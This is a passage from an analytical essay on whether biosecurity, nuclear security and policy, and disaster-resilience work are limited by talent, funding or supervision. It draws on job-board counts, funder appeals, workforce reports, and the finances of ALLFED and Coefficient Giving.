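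A field can be small because it lacks candidates, employers or money, and a head count can't tell these apart.

### Projects without owners

In 2026 Bakerlee published a list of ten projects that he wants someone to take charge of, each with a target and a date.

One project is to stockpile enough respirators to protect all critical workers for at least six months, in at least three countries with a combined population of 500 million, by the end of 2027. ProEquip, which Coefficient Giving funds, is already working on this in the United States. Taking on another country would mostly involve procurement, logistics and politics. Someone would have to estimate how many workers count as critical, choose between disposable and reusable masks, arrange storage and distribution, and persuade a government or a donor to pay.

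Another project is a guide that untrained people could follow to turn a bedroom into a cleanroom with fans, filters, tape and blankets, in case a lethal pathogen persists in outdoor air. The target is to cut airborne particles up to ten micrometres across by a factor of 1,000 for at least a week. In rough tests with tape and towels, Bakerlee's colleagues achieved a factor of about 30, but that figure is for the particle sizes that are hardest to filter, so it isn't directly comparable with the target. The project needs someone who can measure aerosols and run careful experiments, and who will test the instructions on people who have never done anything like it.

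Work on mirror life calls for policy skills. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms, and would probably evade many immune defences. Nobody has made them, and Bakerlee wants binding restrictions by the end of 2028 in every jurisdiction where they could be made. About ten people work on this full-time. He thinks a serious newcomer could become a strong voice on the subject in their own country within months.

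The last project on the list is to headhunt leaders for the others, so that every project has a capable owner by the end of 2026.

Bakerlee says that a lack of technical expertise or credentials rarely holds these projects back. He thinks the field is short of people who are committed, have good judgement and can get things done without instructions. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, writing in a personal capacity, similarly appealed for "agentic" people of any background, but also asked for a track record of getting things done quickly. The track record probably matters, because few people in their first job could meet a target like persuading several governments to build stockpiles within two years.

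None of the ten projects is an ordinary job vacancy. For most of them, nobody has yet set up an organisation that could hire, pay and manage someone. The shortage may be real, but it wouldn't appear on a job board, and applicants can't fill it by sending a CV.

### Money looking for proposals

Coefficient Giving has backed its appeal with money. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed on 11 May 2026, invited anyone to describe a project in up to 500 words. The biosecurity team expected to award more than $100 million during the year. It gave priority to four kinds of work:

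- stopping transmission, mainly through clean air and protective equipment
- technical safeguards, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA
- policy and advocacy
- field-building

In announcing the request, Coefficient Giving said it wanted to spend more and faster, and that people with exciting proposals were often too slow to ask for money. This is stronger evidence of a shortage than an employer's remark that good people are hard to find, because it came with an offer of funding.

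A budget of $100 million would be about $625,000 for each of Bakerlee's 160 people. Much of the money will go to equipment and research, and some to people outside his count. Even so, a lack of money probably isn't why the ten projects have no owners.

Other parts of biosecurity may well be funding-constrained. In its request, the team said it was much less likely to fund several areas outside its core priorities, including early detection by genetic sequencing, rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light and medical countermeasures that work against many pathogens. But Abbey's appeal lists detection and medical countermeasures among four kinds of defence that newcomers should work on. Someone who trains in either might find that the funder encouraging them has little money for their project. There are other routes, since Coefficient Giving also funds grantmaking by Blueprint Biosecurity,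 a non-profit that has issued its own request for proposals on detection.

The number of good proposals that Coefficient Giving received would help test whether the field lacks people who can lead projects. If good proposals ran out before the money did, the field lacks such people, but if Coefficient Giving turned down many good ones, the field has more of them than its appeals imply. The team has since said it will set a high bar for proposals sent outside the round and won't answer all of them, so a potential founder who missed the deadline may have to wait.

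### What young applicants report

Young people who want to work in biosecurity describe a very different job market. One, who became interested in 2023 and is better suited to policy than to biology, found plenty of courses and short fellowships but few routes from them to a full-time job. Some fellowships are closed to beginners. For example, the *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has required a graduate degree, current doctoral study or three years' experience.

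The applicant blamed employers' lack of time. Small non-profits need people who can contribute immediately, and it is easier to redirect a former congressional aide, a microbiologist or a Google engineer than to train a 22-year-old. Young people also hear that a PhD takes too long, then see that job after job requires one. The applicant wanted advisers to say so if meaningful work in the field takes five to ten years of building expertise first, and to set out clearly any quicker routes for people with particular skills.

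One commenter disagreed that anyone was misleading young people, since hardly anyone had been pushing them into biosecurity. He thought the field had recruited badly for years and had only recently begun to improve. He also thought that most readers of the forum could quickly make useful contributions, but that many would lack the motivation, strategy or grit. He may be right, but being able to contribute doesn't guarantee paid work. Someone could test a home-made air filter next weekend, for example, but would still need funding to do it for a year.

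Two almost identical questions on discussion forums, probably by the same person, asked whether biosecurity had too many applicants. In one, about laboratory and computational biology, the poster repeated a rumour of 50 or more qualified applicants per role. In the other, an engineering undergraduate inferred the same ratio from current job listings and said that every relevant entry-level post on LinkedIn had at least 300 applicants.

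Neither figure is good evidence. The ratio of 50 is hearsay in one question and an impression in the other, and an outsider can't tell from a listing how many applicants are qualified. The figure of 300 is at least based on something the student saw, but it covers an unknown number of posts and doesn't account for applicants' skills or right to work in the country. The two numbers would be consistent if one applicant in six were qualified, but nobody checked this. As with fellowships, the same people may have applied for many of the posts, so there could be far fewer than 300 people per job.

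### How many junior jobs there are

Conor Barnes answered the first applicant with a count of the biosecurity roles that the 80,000 Hours job board had posted in 2025.

| Experience level | Roles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Entry level only | 32 | 11% |
| Entry level or junior | 12 | 4% |
| Junior only (1 to 4 years) | 69 | 24% |
| Junior or mid-level | 31 | 11% |
| Mid-level only (5 to 9 years) | 73 | 25% |
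| Mid-level or senior | 20 | 7% |
| Senior only (10 or more years) | 40 | 14% |
| Several levels | 10 | 3% |
| Total | 287 | |

On these figures, 113 of the 287 roles, or 39 per cent, were for entry-level or junior applicants only. Barnes agreed that junior people have few opportunities, but doubted that employers' preference for experience was the reason. He also cautioned that the board does not list every role.

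The counts of junior roles in biosecurity and AI safety use different definitions, so comparing them may overstate how much easier biosecurity is to enter. The 80,000 Hours label "junior" extends to four years' experience, while the AIS Hiring Snapshot, which found that only 6 per cent of open AI safety roles were clearly open to people early in their careers, stopped at two. Only 44 of the biosecurity roles, or 15 per cent, carried an entry-level label without also being aimed at mid-level or senior people.

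The board also covers a wider field than Bakerlee does. It posted 287 biosecurity roles in 2025, while he counts 160 people working full-time on the worst biological threats. A field that small could hardly advertise so many jobs in a year, so many of them must have been in broader work on pandemics and health security. The narrower field probably had well under 113 junior jobs.

Barnes's count is based on what employers advertised, and another commenter pointed out that the people they hired could have been more experienced than the advertisements required, particularly where competition was strong. The applicant agreed, and said that most "junior" listings fell into two groups. Some were part-time projects or invitations to express interest. Others were full-time jobs open to junior people but also accepted senior candidates or asked for a master's degree or PhD. The applicant guessed that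 a young person without a PhD would be competitive for at most five to ten of the entry-level positions then on the board.

That guess came from one person's search, mainly in the United States. To settle the dispute, someone would have to look up who got the 113 jobs and how much experience they had.

### What employers advertise and whom they hire

Employers' announcements give some idea of who gets hired. The July 2026 newsletter lists 15 job titles at ten organisations, plus a pool of contractors. Six of the titles are plainly senior, such as chief operating officer at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund, and head of chemical, biological and nuclear threat modelling at Google DeepMind. The three that sound possible for someone early in their career are all administrative: operations coordinator, executive director's associate and executive assistant. The other six, which include researchers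 and programme officers at Blueprint Biosecurity, could be at almost any level.

The same issue lists eight people who had recently joined three organisations, and none has an obviously junior title. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, hired an associate director, a senior adviser and a senior policy manager for its biosecurity unit. But organisations are more likely to announce a distinguished adviser than a research assistant, so newsletters probably overrepresent senior hires.

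Employers with laboratories seem more open to beginners. Tessa and Anemone (2026), in *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026*, report that Active Site, which studies how advanced AI affects laboratory biology, had taken on eight people, including two interns, two fellows from an outside programme and three associate scientists. But its next openings were mostly more senior, including leads for policy and AI evaluation. SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs and tests AI models' biological abilities, had made five hires across laboratory and computational roles.

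A SecureBio staff member told the young applicant that the organisation had hired mostly senior people, but had a relatively junior opening for an engineer to analyse genetic data and would love to see more candidates. The post required at least two years' experience in industry or academia and no further degree. SecureBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* listed a salary of $110,000 to $150,000, with up to $4,500 for whoever recommended the successful candidate. SecureBio would have little reason to offer this bonus if 50 qualified people had already applied, though at only 3 or 4 per cent of a year's pay, it may just be cheap advertising.

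In another advertisement, SecureBio offers one job under two titles, *Operations Associate/Specialist*. The title depends on the candidate's experience and on what they are ready to own "from day one", so a recent graduate can apply but competes directly with people who have done the work before.

Shortages have also changed with funding. According to *Software Engineering at SecureBio* (2025), SecureBio once had to turn away promising software engineers because hiring depended on money and strategy. It now pays for referrals to such engineers.

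### Public-health cuts are a different problem

News reports of staff shortages in American public health do not necessarily show that biosecurity needs recruits. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public-health agency, has about 30 per cent fewer employees than in spring 2025, a loss of more than 3,800 people, according to a staff union analysis reported in CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency*.

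The parts of the agency closest to pandemic work have shrunk less. Common Dreams' *Trump and RFK Jr.'s Gutting of CDC 'Should Terrify Everyone,' Advocates Say* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, reports that the centre for emerging and animal-borne diseases had lost nearly 300 employees and the respiratory disease centre nearly 200, about 17 per cent in each case. The administration reversed many of the layoffs it made in October 2025, but the Pandora Report (2025), a biodefence newsletter, says that critical biodefence and preparedness teams were still cut deeply.

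The CDC has hired few replacements. It made 95 new hires between January and July 2026, according to a union analysis in The Pulse of NH's *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts*. The union says this equals 16.5 per cent of the employees lost to formal layoffs, which implies about 576 people were laid off. The new hires equal only 2.5 per cent of all 3,800 departures, including retirements and resignations.

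The union also counts about 50 "zombie" programmes, which have money from Congress but few people to do the work. The Associated Press's *CDC Has Zombie Programs* (2026) gives Alzheimer's disease, drowning and rape prevention as examples, and others deal with smoking, epilepsy and sickle cell disease. These programmes aren't constrained by talent or funding, so more applicants wouldn't help. In many cases the experts are on paid leave, and the government won't let them work while courts consider the layoffs.

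None of these figures measures demand for work on engineered pandemics. When a government cuts a post, it has decided not to employ anyone in it, so the cut isn't evidence that suitable people are hard to find. The cuts may make private biosecurity work more valuable, because fewer officials are watching for outbreaks, but they also put experienced people on the job market. If one in 50 of the 3,800 who left wanted a job in Bakerlee's field, there would be 76 new candidates for a field of 160, and most would have better credentials than a recent graduate.

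Federal demand for biotechnology skills is also a separate matter. According to a fact sheet for the proposed *National Security Biotechnology Workforce Act of 2026* (2026), agencies want laboratory staff, programme managers, regulators and inspectors who understand biotechnology. Some of these people might work on engineered pathogens, but the need extends across government. The Association of Public Health Laboratories' *2026 Laboratory Workforce Profile Survey Summary Report* (2026) covers turnover and job satisfaction among state and local laboratory staff. High turnover there would be a general workforce shortage.

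### Founders, engineers, policy staff or juniors

The strongest case is for a shortage of founders, although it comes mostly from one funder and people close to it. Coefficient Giving has money to spend on projects that have no owner. It has said it might fund an incubator to match co-founders, and it has recommended a grant for a biosecurity accelerator. In early 2026 the Oxford Biosecurity Group also opened a database for people who want to lead projects or start organisations.

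Calls for physical engineers are older. In *Biosecurity needs engineers and materials scientists*, Bradshaw (2021) wrote that people from biology, medicine, epidemiology and public policy dominated the part of biosecurity close to effective altruism. He wanted engineers who could improve protective equipment and design buildings that limit the spread of disease. Bakerlee's list shows that much of this work still needs doing. One project is a particle sensor small enough to wear inside a respirator. It would either cost less than a dollar to stockpile or be quick to manufacture in a crisis.

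The engineering undergraduate who asked about competition wanted to work on disease sensors and air monitoring, which is close to what this project requires. The student found hardly any such jobs, and many of those were senior. Engineers are needed for this work, but few employers have jobs for them. Until someone starts or expands an organisation that builds these devices, another engineer with the right skills may only add to the competition for existing jobs.

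Companies might create some of the missing jobs. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes three that have together raised $49 million: Valthos (software), Red Queen Bio (treatments for bioterrorism threats) and Aclid (DNA screening). Its author thinks they are worth having but can't see how they will make money, since the usual customers for such work are government agencies. As the post describes them, none of the three makes masks, air filters or sensors.

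Policy organisations seem to want people who already have contacts and standing. A contributor to *Risky Business*, a blog from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes spending a decade building a professional reputation before joining the organisation in 2022. A commenter on the young applicant's post said that biosecurity policy depends heavily on relationships and that this shuts out capable researchers from poorer countries. If so, some of the shortage of experienced policy staff comes from where employers look. Mirror life may be an exception, because the subject is so new that few people have long experience of it.

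There is little sign of a general shortage of juniors. SecureBio wanted more candidates for a fairly junior bioinformatics engineer post, but it was looking for a specific technical skill and two years' experience. Training more beginners would also require more supervisors. The Centre for Effective Altruism employee who called for agentic people had helped to launch nearly three mentored research programmes, and named mentor availability as the biggest constraint on such programmes. In the same appeal, the employee said that people were the field's main constraint, which is consistent if the missing people are those able to lead a project or supervise someone else. Most of the appeal's advice to students was to organise events, start campus groups, write for college papers and persuade older professionals to change careers.

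New founders would eventually create junior jobs, but probably not many at first. If each of the nine projects besides headhunting found an owner who hired five people, the field would gain nine owners and 45 employees, an increase of about a third on Bakerlee's 160. If 39 per cent of those employees were entry-level or junior, as on the 80,000 Hours board, there would be about 18 new junior jobs.

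## Nuclear work: an industry short of workers and a small policy field

A "nuclear talent shortage" can refer to any of three labour markets. Power companies and their suppliers need staff to build and run reactors. Governments and plant owners need staff to guard nuclear material and maintain nuclear weapons. A much smaller group of think tanks, universities and officials works on arms control, deterrence and the escalation of conflicts into nuclear war. Most figures in circulation describe the power industry, which has little to do with preventing nuclear war.

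### The power industry

The American nuclear energy sector employed 67,900 people in 2024, almost the same as the year before, according to the Department of Energy's *3 Workforce Trends in Nuclear Energy in 2025* (2025). Over 80 per cent of employers in nuclear construction, manufacturing, utilities and related services reported at least some difficulty hiring. Among manufacturers in nuclear power generation, 63 per cent called hiring "very difficult", a larger share than in any other kind of electricity generation.

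The 80 per cent figure is less striking when compared with the energy sector as a whole. The Energy Workforce Advisory Board (2025), which advises the department, reports that 76 per cent of all energy employers had at least some difficulty in the previous year's survey. The 63 per cent figure is better evidence of a shortage, but it describes a tiny industry. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear workforce continues to grow, report finds* counts 1,726 manufacturing jobs and 2,150 construction jobs in nuclear power generation in 2023. Construction employers expected to grow by 9.2 per cent, or about 200 jobs.

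Accounts of the nuclear workforce often cite a much larger number, 600,000 vacancies, but that covers all American construction and manufacturing. The Department of Energy's *2026 United States Energy & Employment Report* (2026) puts employment in those two industries at about 8.6 million and 12.6 million, so 600,000 vacancies would be roughly three for every 100 jobs. At the same rate, nuclear construction and manufacturing would have about 110 vacancies combined. The true number is probably higher, since these employers find hiring unusually hard, but it must be far below 600,000.

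Forecasts of nuclear employment vary with the number of reactors that companies are expected to build. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023), a study for the Idaho National Laboratory, estimates that the industry needs about 4,000 hires a year just to keep existing reactors running. It also cites a government projection of 375,000 jobs if nuclear power expands greatly. The National Center for Energy Analytics (2026) expects far fewer jobs. In its middle scenario, direct nuclear jobs rise from 52,900 in 2025 to about 66,000 in 2031, then fall to 60,800 by 2035.

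Recent growth fits the lower forecast, which implies about 2,200 extra jobs a year until 2031. The Department of Energy's *President Trump's Energy Dominance Agenda is Delivering for American Energy Workers* (2026) reports that nuclear power added 2,300 workers, or 4 per cent, in the latest annual count. At 2,300 extra workers a year, the industry would need well over a century to reach 375,000.

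Jobs in the industry can still be attractive. The median reactor operator earns $122,610 and the median nuclear technician $104,240, and many such jobs don't require a four-year degree. These are good reasons to work at a power station, but they are unrelated to nuclear weapons.

### Guards, engineers and weapons laboratories

The fullest recent account of the security workforce is *Securing the Future*, which Christina McAllister wrote for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, in March 2026. She reviewed existing studies, held an online discussion with 12 specialists and conducted 17 interviews, some with people who had also been invited to the discussion. The Navy sent written answers. A government shutdown in October 2025 kept some invited officials from joining the discussion.

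This work was not a survey and did not count applicants or vacancies across the field. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, paid for it and is also one of the employers it describes. The findings are therefore more useful for explaining why security employers struggle than for estimating how many workers they lack.

McAllister also uses "nuclear security" broadly. She includes all of the roughly 62,000 people at the NNSA and its laboratories and plants, among them weapons researchers, production workers and administrators. She also covers military guards and security staff at power stations. The table gives her main evidence for each group.

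| Group | Evidence on staffing | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA federal staff (about 2,000) | Budget request for 2,003 staff, against an estimated need for 2,369 | Heavy workload, competition for technical skills |
| NNSA laboratories and plants (over 60,000 contractors) | Median time in the job down from 12 years to eight | Slow promotion, pay, expensive housing |
| Air Force nuclear guards (about 6,000) | Roughly 95 per cent of posts filled | Remote bases, few experienced mid-level officers |
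| Navy nuclear guards (about 1,000) | 95 per cent of posts filled across the Navy's security force | Competition from private employers |
| Power-station security staff | 15.6 per cent left in 2022 | Shift work, fewer recruits from the military |

The NNSA's gap of 366 people results partly from a budget decision. A 2020 agency study set the target of 2,369 people for 2026, but the government then asked Congress to fund only 2,003. The government also fired about 350 NNSA employees in February 2025 and then rehired them, and McAllister found no lasting effect on the agency.

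The laboratories and plants are mainly short of mid-career staff. More than half of the 62,000 workers have been at their site for less than five years, and about 18 per cent are eligible to retire. Some of the recent arrivals will have brought experience from elsewhere, but a 2022 RAND study cited by McAllister found the same pattern in staff ages, with plenty of people near the start or end of their careers and too few in between.

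The Air Force has a supervision problem similar to the one in AI safety. It promotes people for breadth of experience, so guards with nuclear training move to other work before they have taught their successors. Their replacements, sergeants who should be training the juniors, often have to learn the job alongside them. A career path that let specialists stay would fix this in a way that better recruits wouldn't.

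Federal hiring rules and security clearances slow recruitment, and many people who might suit the work don't know it exists. Power stations recruit many guards from the military, so higher military pay has cut the supply of guards. Specialists at the discussion also reported more failed background checks because of drug use. Recruits often leave because they have few chances of promotion. Laboratory staff who want to learn a new area can find that project sponsors will pay only for existing experts.

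As with engineers in biosecurity, no employer is trying to hire some of the people needed. Specialists told the Stimson Center that only a few of the companies designing small reactors have security experts on their design teams. They also said that weak demand from industry was an obstacle to creating a professional certificate in nuclear security.

James Chamberlain, a human-resources specialist whose 2025 commentary the Stimson Center cites, goes further and calls scarcity in the nuclear sector a myth. He thinks capable people are interested but give up because employers are slow and tell them too little. The complaints about clearances and federal hiring partly support him, but they don't explain why experienced staff leave.

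Most of the Stimson Center recommendations aim to keep experienced people or bring them in from elsewhere. Under these proposals, employers would create clearer career paths, offer more training and exchanges between sites, and hire retired experts as consultants and teachers. They would also drop unnecessary degree requirements and recruit from industries such as oil, aerospace and chemicals. Other proposals cover pay, housing, offices, sexual harassment and working hours. This advice fits the evidence of a mid-career gap. The report also recommends continued spending on nuclear lessons in schools, but that could not help with the gap for about two decades.

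Federal vacancies can be severe without having much bearing on catastrophic risk. Nuclear News' *GAO* (2026) describes an audit of the Department of Energy office that cleans up radioactive waste from weapons production. The office's staff fell from 1,272 to 856 between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, and 45 per cent of its posts were vacant. That implies about 1,560 posts, nearly a fifth of which would be empty even at the 2023 staffing level. The waste can harm people nearby, but it could not kill a large share of humanity.

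### The policy field after MacArthur

Non-governmental work on arms control and deterrence relies heavily on a few foundations. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used a database kept by the Peace and Security Funders Group, a network of donors, to estimate that private philanthropy gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues. If all of it paid for staff at $150,000 each, including overheads, it would support about 310 people. The real number is lower, because grants also pay for travel, events and publications. Universities and governments employ others, but philanthropy supports less than a hundredth as many people as work in nuclear energy.

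About $15 million of the $47 million came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. It had given just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020, and added $30 million in final grants, the last paid at the end of 2023, according to the foundation's *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (2024). The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that a review of the programme found no "line-of-sight" to its main goals. One of those goals was a negotiated agreement by 2030 on material that could be used in weapons. The foundation evidently left because it doubted that its grants would achieve this, so its departure is weak evidence about whether the organisations it supported had enough staff.

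Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, expected to give around $10 million a year in MacArthur's place. Toma therefore put the gap after 2023 at about $5 million a year, enough for 33 people at $150,000 each. Founders Pledge repeats her estimate but is not an independent source, because a fund it runs gave her work a grant. On Toma's figures, MacArthur's exit removed about a third of philanthropic funding for nuclear security, rather than the half reported in some accounts, and Longview would replace most of that. However, Longview had only planned to give $10 million, and the gap would double if it gave half as much.

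Toma also predicted, with "very high confidence", a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. An 11 per cent fall in total funding would hardly cause that on its own. Her stronger argument is about which organisations lost the money. MacArthur gave flexible, multi-year grants, and some of the organisations it supported had few other large donors, so they might have to close even if the field's total income barely changed.

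The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) describes what followed, drawing on 62 interviews with grantees, other funders and outside experts. Ten established organisations had received $12.8 million to help them survive the foundation's departure. Nearly half found some replacement funding, but most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees had noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. The evaluation also found that the same people had led the field for decades and that newcomers struggled to establish themselves.

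MacArthur spent $5.5 million of its final grants on bringing new people and organisations into the field, while withdrawing funding that might have paid newcomers' salaries.

This suggests that think tanks lack money for salaries more than they lack candidates. An employer with money but few suitable candidates would try hard to keep its recent recruits. The evidence is thin, though. About half the interviews were with grantees, who had reason to stress money, and only a few of them mentioned the departures. Nobody counted how many people applied for each post. The field may also run short of senior people if its leaders retire after decades in charge, because some of their potential successors may have left for lack of funding.

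Government money is going mainly to weapons. The Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48* lists about $2.3 billion in extra funding for the NNSA from 2025 legislation. That is almost 50 times Toma's estimate of total yearly philanthropic funding, and $400 million of the extra money is for a single new warhead. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Without a treaty to carry out, governments may employ fewer arms-control specialists just as the danger grows. Air Force officials told the Stimson Center that the 2025 staff cuts had also driven out experienced civilian nuclear experts. Recent graduates will struggle to compete with any of these experts who apply to think tanks.

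### How an industry figure misleads a graduate

The nuclear industry needs 4,000 new workers a year to run power stations. Nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity, but the industry's shortage doesn't show that work to prevent such a war also needs more people. A graduate in international relations who wants to make nuclear war less likely wouldn't be qualified for most of these jobs, and filling one wouldn't change the chance of a war.

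A well-qualified engineer who easily gets one of the 4,000 jobs could make the opposite mistake of assuming that they are reducing catastrophic risk because their employer was short of staff.

The graduate would need figures for the policy field instead. Suppose philanthropy pays for 300 policy jobs, a tenth of them open up each year, and a third of those openings suit beginners. That makes ten junior openings a year. If 100 suitable graduates want them, 90 will not get one, whether the power industry needs 4,000 workers or 40,000.

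The most useful figure would be the share of funded junior posts in arms control and deterrence that stay empty after a proper search. The field would be talent-constrained if half of these posts stayed empty, and funding-constrained if each drew ten suitable applicants and employers couldn't afford more posts.

### Whether a general shortage still matters

A general workforce shortage can still affect catastrophic risk if safety and security employers recruit from the same pool as everyone else, and there is good evidence that some do. Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, told Congress that her agency competes with established and emerging industries for a limited supply of talent. RAND found that it also competes with the Defense Department and its own contractors. Specialists told the Stimson Center that cybersecurity experts who can protect industrial control systems are already scarce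 and expensive. If reactor builders hire more of them, weapons sites may have to pay more or accept weaker candidates.

How much one more entrant helps depends on what share of the jobs in that pool involve protecting weapons or dangerous material. Suppose the pool supplies 4,000 jobs a year and 200 of them involve this work. An entrant who takes whatever job comes up has a 5 per cent chance of landing in one, so filling one security post would take 20 such entrants on average. Someone who trains in industrial cybersecurity and applies directly to a weapons laboratory could fill one alone. The pool overlaps even less with policy work, since few welders or reactor operators would otherwise have become arms-control analysts.

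More staff could also increase the risk. The MacArthur Foundation evaluation describes long-running distrust between people who promote nuclear energy and people who work on nuclear security. Energy advocates think the benefits of new reactors outweigh the danger that they help more countries acquire weapons, while security specialists are more cautious. If the specialists are right, an engineer who joins a short-staffed reactor company speeds up the expansion that worries them.

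It is harder to agree on whether filling jobs at the weapons laboratories reduces catastrophic risk. People who believe that a modern, reliable arsenal prevents war will think an extra warhead engineer reduces the risk, while those who believe that a build-up makes war more likely will think the same engineer increases it. Even a long-standing vacancy at a laboratory is not evidence for either view.

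Guarding weapons is useful on either view, because both sides want to prevent theft and sabotage. The armed forces require only a high-school diploma for this work and have filled most of the posts. But the Air Force has done so by prioritising nuclear posts and leaving other security jobs understaffed, and it estimates that modernisation could require up to 1,000 more guards. A general shortage of military recruits could therefore weaken nuclear security, whereas a shortage of welders would not.

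## A resilience charity short of money and a funder short of staff

Nuclear policy groups seem to be shorter of money for salaries than of candidates, but the evidence comes mostly from interviews. Two organisations in neighbouring fields have published more about what limits them. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a small charity that researches how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. ALLFED halved its budget in 2025 after its main funder reduced support. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants for AI safety and biosecurity in 2026, and appealed for more staff to help spend it.

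### A test with two questions

Effective altruists have argued about talent and money for more than a decade. In its surveys, 80,000 Hours asked employers to put a price on keeping a recent hire, but we can learn little from their answers about the value of new applicants, because an employer would still have to find and train them.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a survey for the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of leaders in the movement. Respondents expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for, but their answer covered the whole movement and may not hold for AI safety.

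Naming a skill still doesn't show whether an employer lacks people who have it or the money to pay them. Two questions help to tell these apart:

- If a donor paid for one more salary, would the organisation fill the post within a few months at its present standard?
- If a suitable person offered to work for nothing, would the organisation produce much more?

| Would it fill a paid post within months? | Would a suitable unpaid person add much? | Likely constraint |
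|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Money |
| No | Yes | Suitable people |
| Either | No | Supervision, or a lack of useful projects |

The first question avoids the flaw in the old survey because it includes the work of finding someone. The salary has to last, since a careful charity won't hire someone it may have to dismiss within a year. The hiring standard also matters, because any employer can fill a post quickly by taking the first applicant, and an employer with an unreasonably high standard will seem short of talent however many people apply.

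### Why ALLFED shrank

ALLFED began in 2017 and studies problems such as how to farm seaweed for food when soot blocks the sun. In a 2025 study listed in ALLFED's review of that year, researchers found that changing which crops farmers grow in each place could roughly double global food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter.

For years, most of ALLFED's money came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that SFF would give far less than expected because the fund was concentrating on AI safety. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger (2025), ALLFED's co-founder and president, asked EA Forum readers for $800,000 to avoid cutting half the budget. Donors who named a sum in the replies had given between $100 and about $6,000. Reaching the target would take more than 130 gifts of the larger size.

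ALLFED cut its team in June 2025. In a second appeal that November, it estimated that sustaining its core team and main projects for a year would cost about $400,000 more than it expected to get from major funders.

The American charity's tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Allfed Institute*, show how sharply its income fell.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
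| 2022 | $0.38 million | None reported | $0.35 million |
| 2023 | $2.53 million | $0.86 million | $2.04 million |
| 2024 | $0.50 million | $1.02 million | $1.76 million |

The filings may omit some of ALLFED's income and spending. ALLFED was moving away from a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money on another's behalf, so the sponsor's accounts probably recorded some of it.

These figures seem inconsistent with an emergency appeal. At the end of 2024 ALLFED had enough to cover almost 21 months of spending at that year's rate, and in 2025 it told applicants in its job advertisement *Fundraising Manager* that "our runway remains healthy". But halving the 2024 spending brings it to about $508,000, close to that year's income of $495,000. ALLFED seems to have cut its costs to match the income it could count on. It could still pay salaries in June, but it couldn't promise to keep paying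 them for several years.

### Whether ALLFED could use more people

ALLFED would probably pass the first part of the test easily. It had just let go of people it wanted to keep and had a list of projects waiting for money. One would study how to survive a nuclear war that also destroys industry and supply chains. Another would plan how to keep vital workers on the job during an extreme pandemic. Each would cost $80,000, roughly enough for one full-time person with support, so $400,000 would cover five posts.

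ALLFED could offer a new post to a former employee or to a volunteer whose work it already knows. Some of its long-standing team members started as volunteers. The one post it created in 2025 was for a fundraiser, which is also consistent with a shortage of money.

ALLFED's use of volunteers helps answer the second question, because volunteers are close to the free worker in the test. ALLFED's undated *Join us* describes a core team of more than 20 staff and interns, which more than doubles when volunteers and board members are included. Those numbers may predate the cuts. Denkenberger took no pay from the charity in 2024.

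On its page for prospective volunteers, also undated, ALLFED asks for help with research and communications but warns that operations and policy have "reached their capacity for volunteers". Every volunteer completes a trial task and then works under a project lead. People who can offer only one to five hours a week may need specialised expertise to be accepted. An extra volunteer would therefore add something in research, but little in policy until ALLFED has the money to hire more staff to guide them. Some of its most expensive unfunded projects, at $60,000 to $140,000 each, are also in policy.

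Volunteering at ALLFED has led some people to jobs elsewhere. A member of its team told the young biosecurity applicant who had complained about the lack of junior jobs that four former volunteers had found paid work in biosecurity, though they had volunteered before ALLFED did much in that field. Without the total number of volunteers, we can't tell how good the odds are. Still, ALLFED's cuts could leave other fields with fewer trained recruits, and only people who can afford to work unpaid can take this route.

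A charity's shortage of money doesn't prove that donors should give it more. ALLFED has published estimates that its work is competitive with AI safety per extra dollar, but its November appeal quotes a reviewer, Nuño Sempere, who strongly disagreed with its figures. He still thought the case for having an organisation in this area was relatively solid. SFF may have decided that AI safety was a better use of its money.

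There is too little evidence to call all resilience work funding-constrained. A separate British charity with close ties to ALLFED reported no income and no spending in 2023 or 2024. According to its annual reports, reproduced in *ALLFED UK*, it will start work once it has secured funding. That is consistent with a shortage of money, but the charity has never operated, so we can't tell how easily it could hire. Universities and governments also pay for resilience work and don't depend on the same donors. ALLFED says that since 2024 most funders of work on catastrophic risk have moved the vast majority of their effort to AI and the biological risks it creates.

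### Coefficient Giving's search for grantmakers

Coefficient Giving has the opposite problem. In May 2026 it described its catastrophic-risk teams as "acutely capacity-constrained" and called people, not funding, its biggest bottleneck (Coefficient Giving, 2026). It wanted to hire more than ten grantmakers and senior generalists for five teams. Grantmakers find and assess projects, recommend how much to give them and sometimes recruit founders for projects that don't exist yet.

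Money was available. The $1 billion for catastrophic risks was separate from another $1 billion that Coefficient Giving (2026) and its partner Good Ventures allocated to programmes recommended by GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective ways to help people in poor countries.

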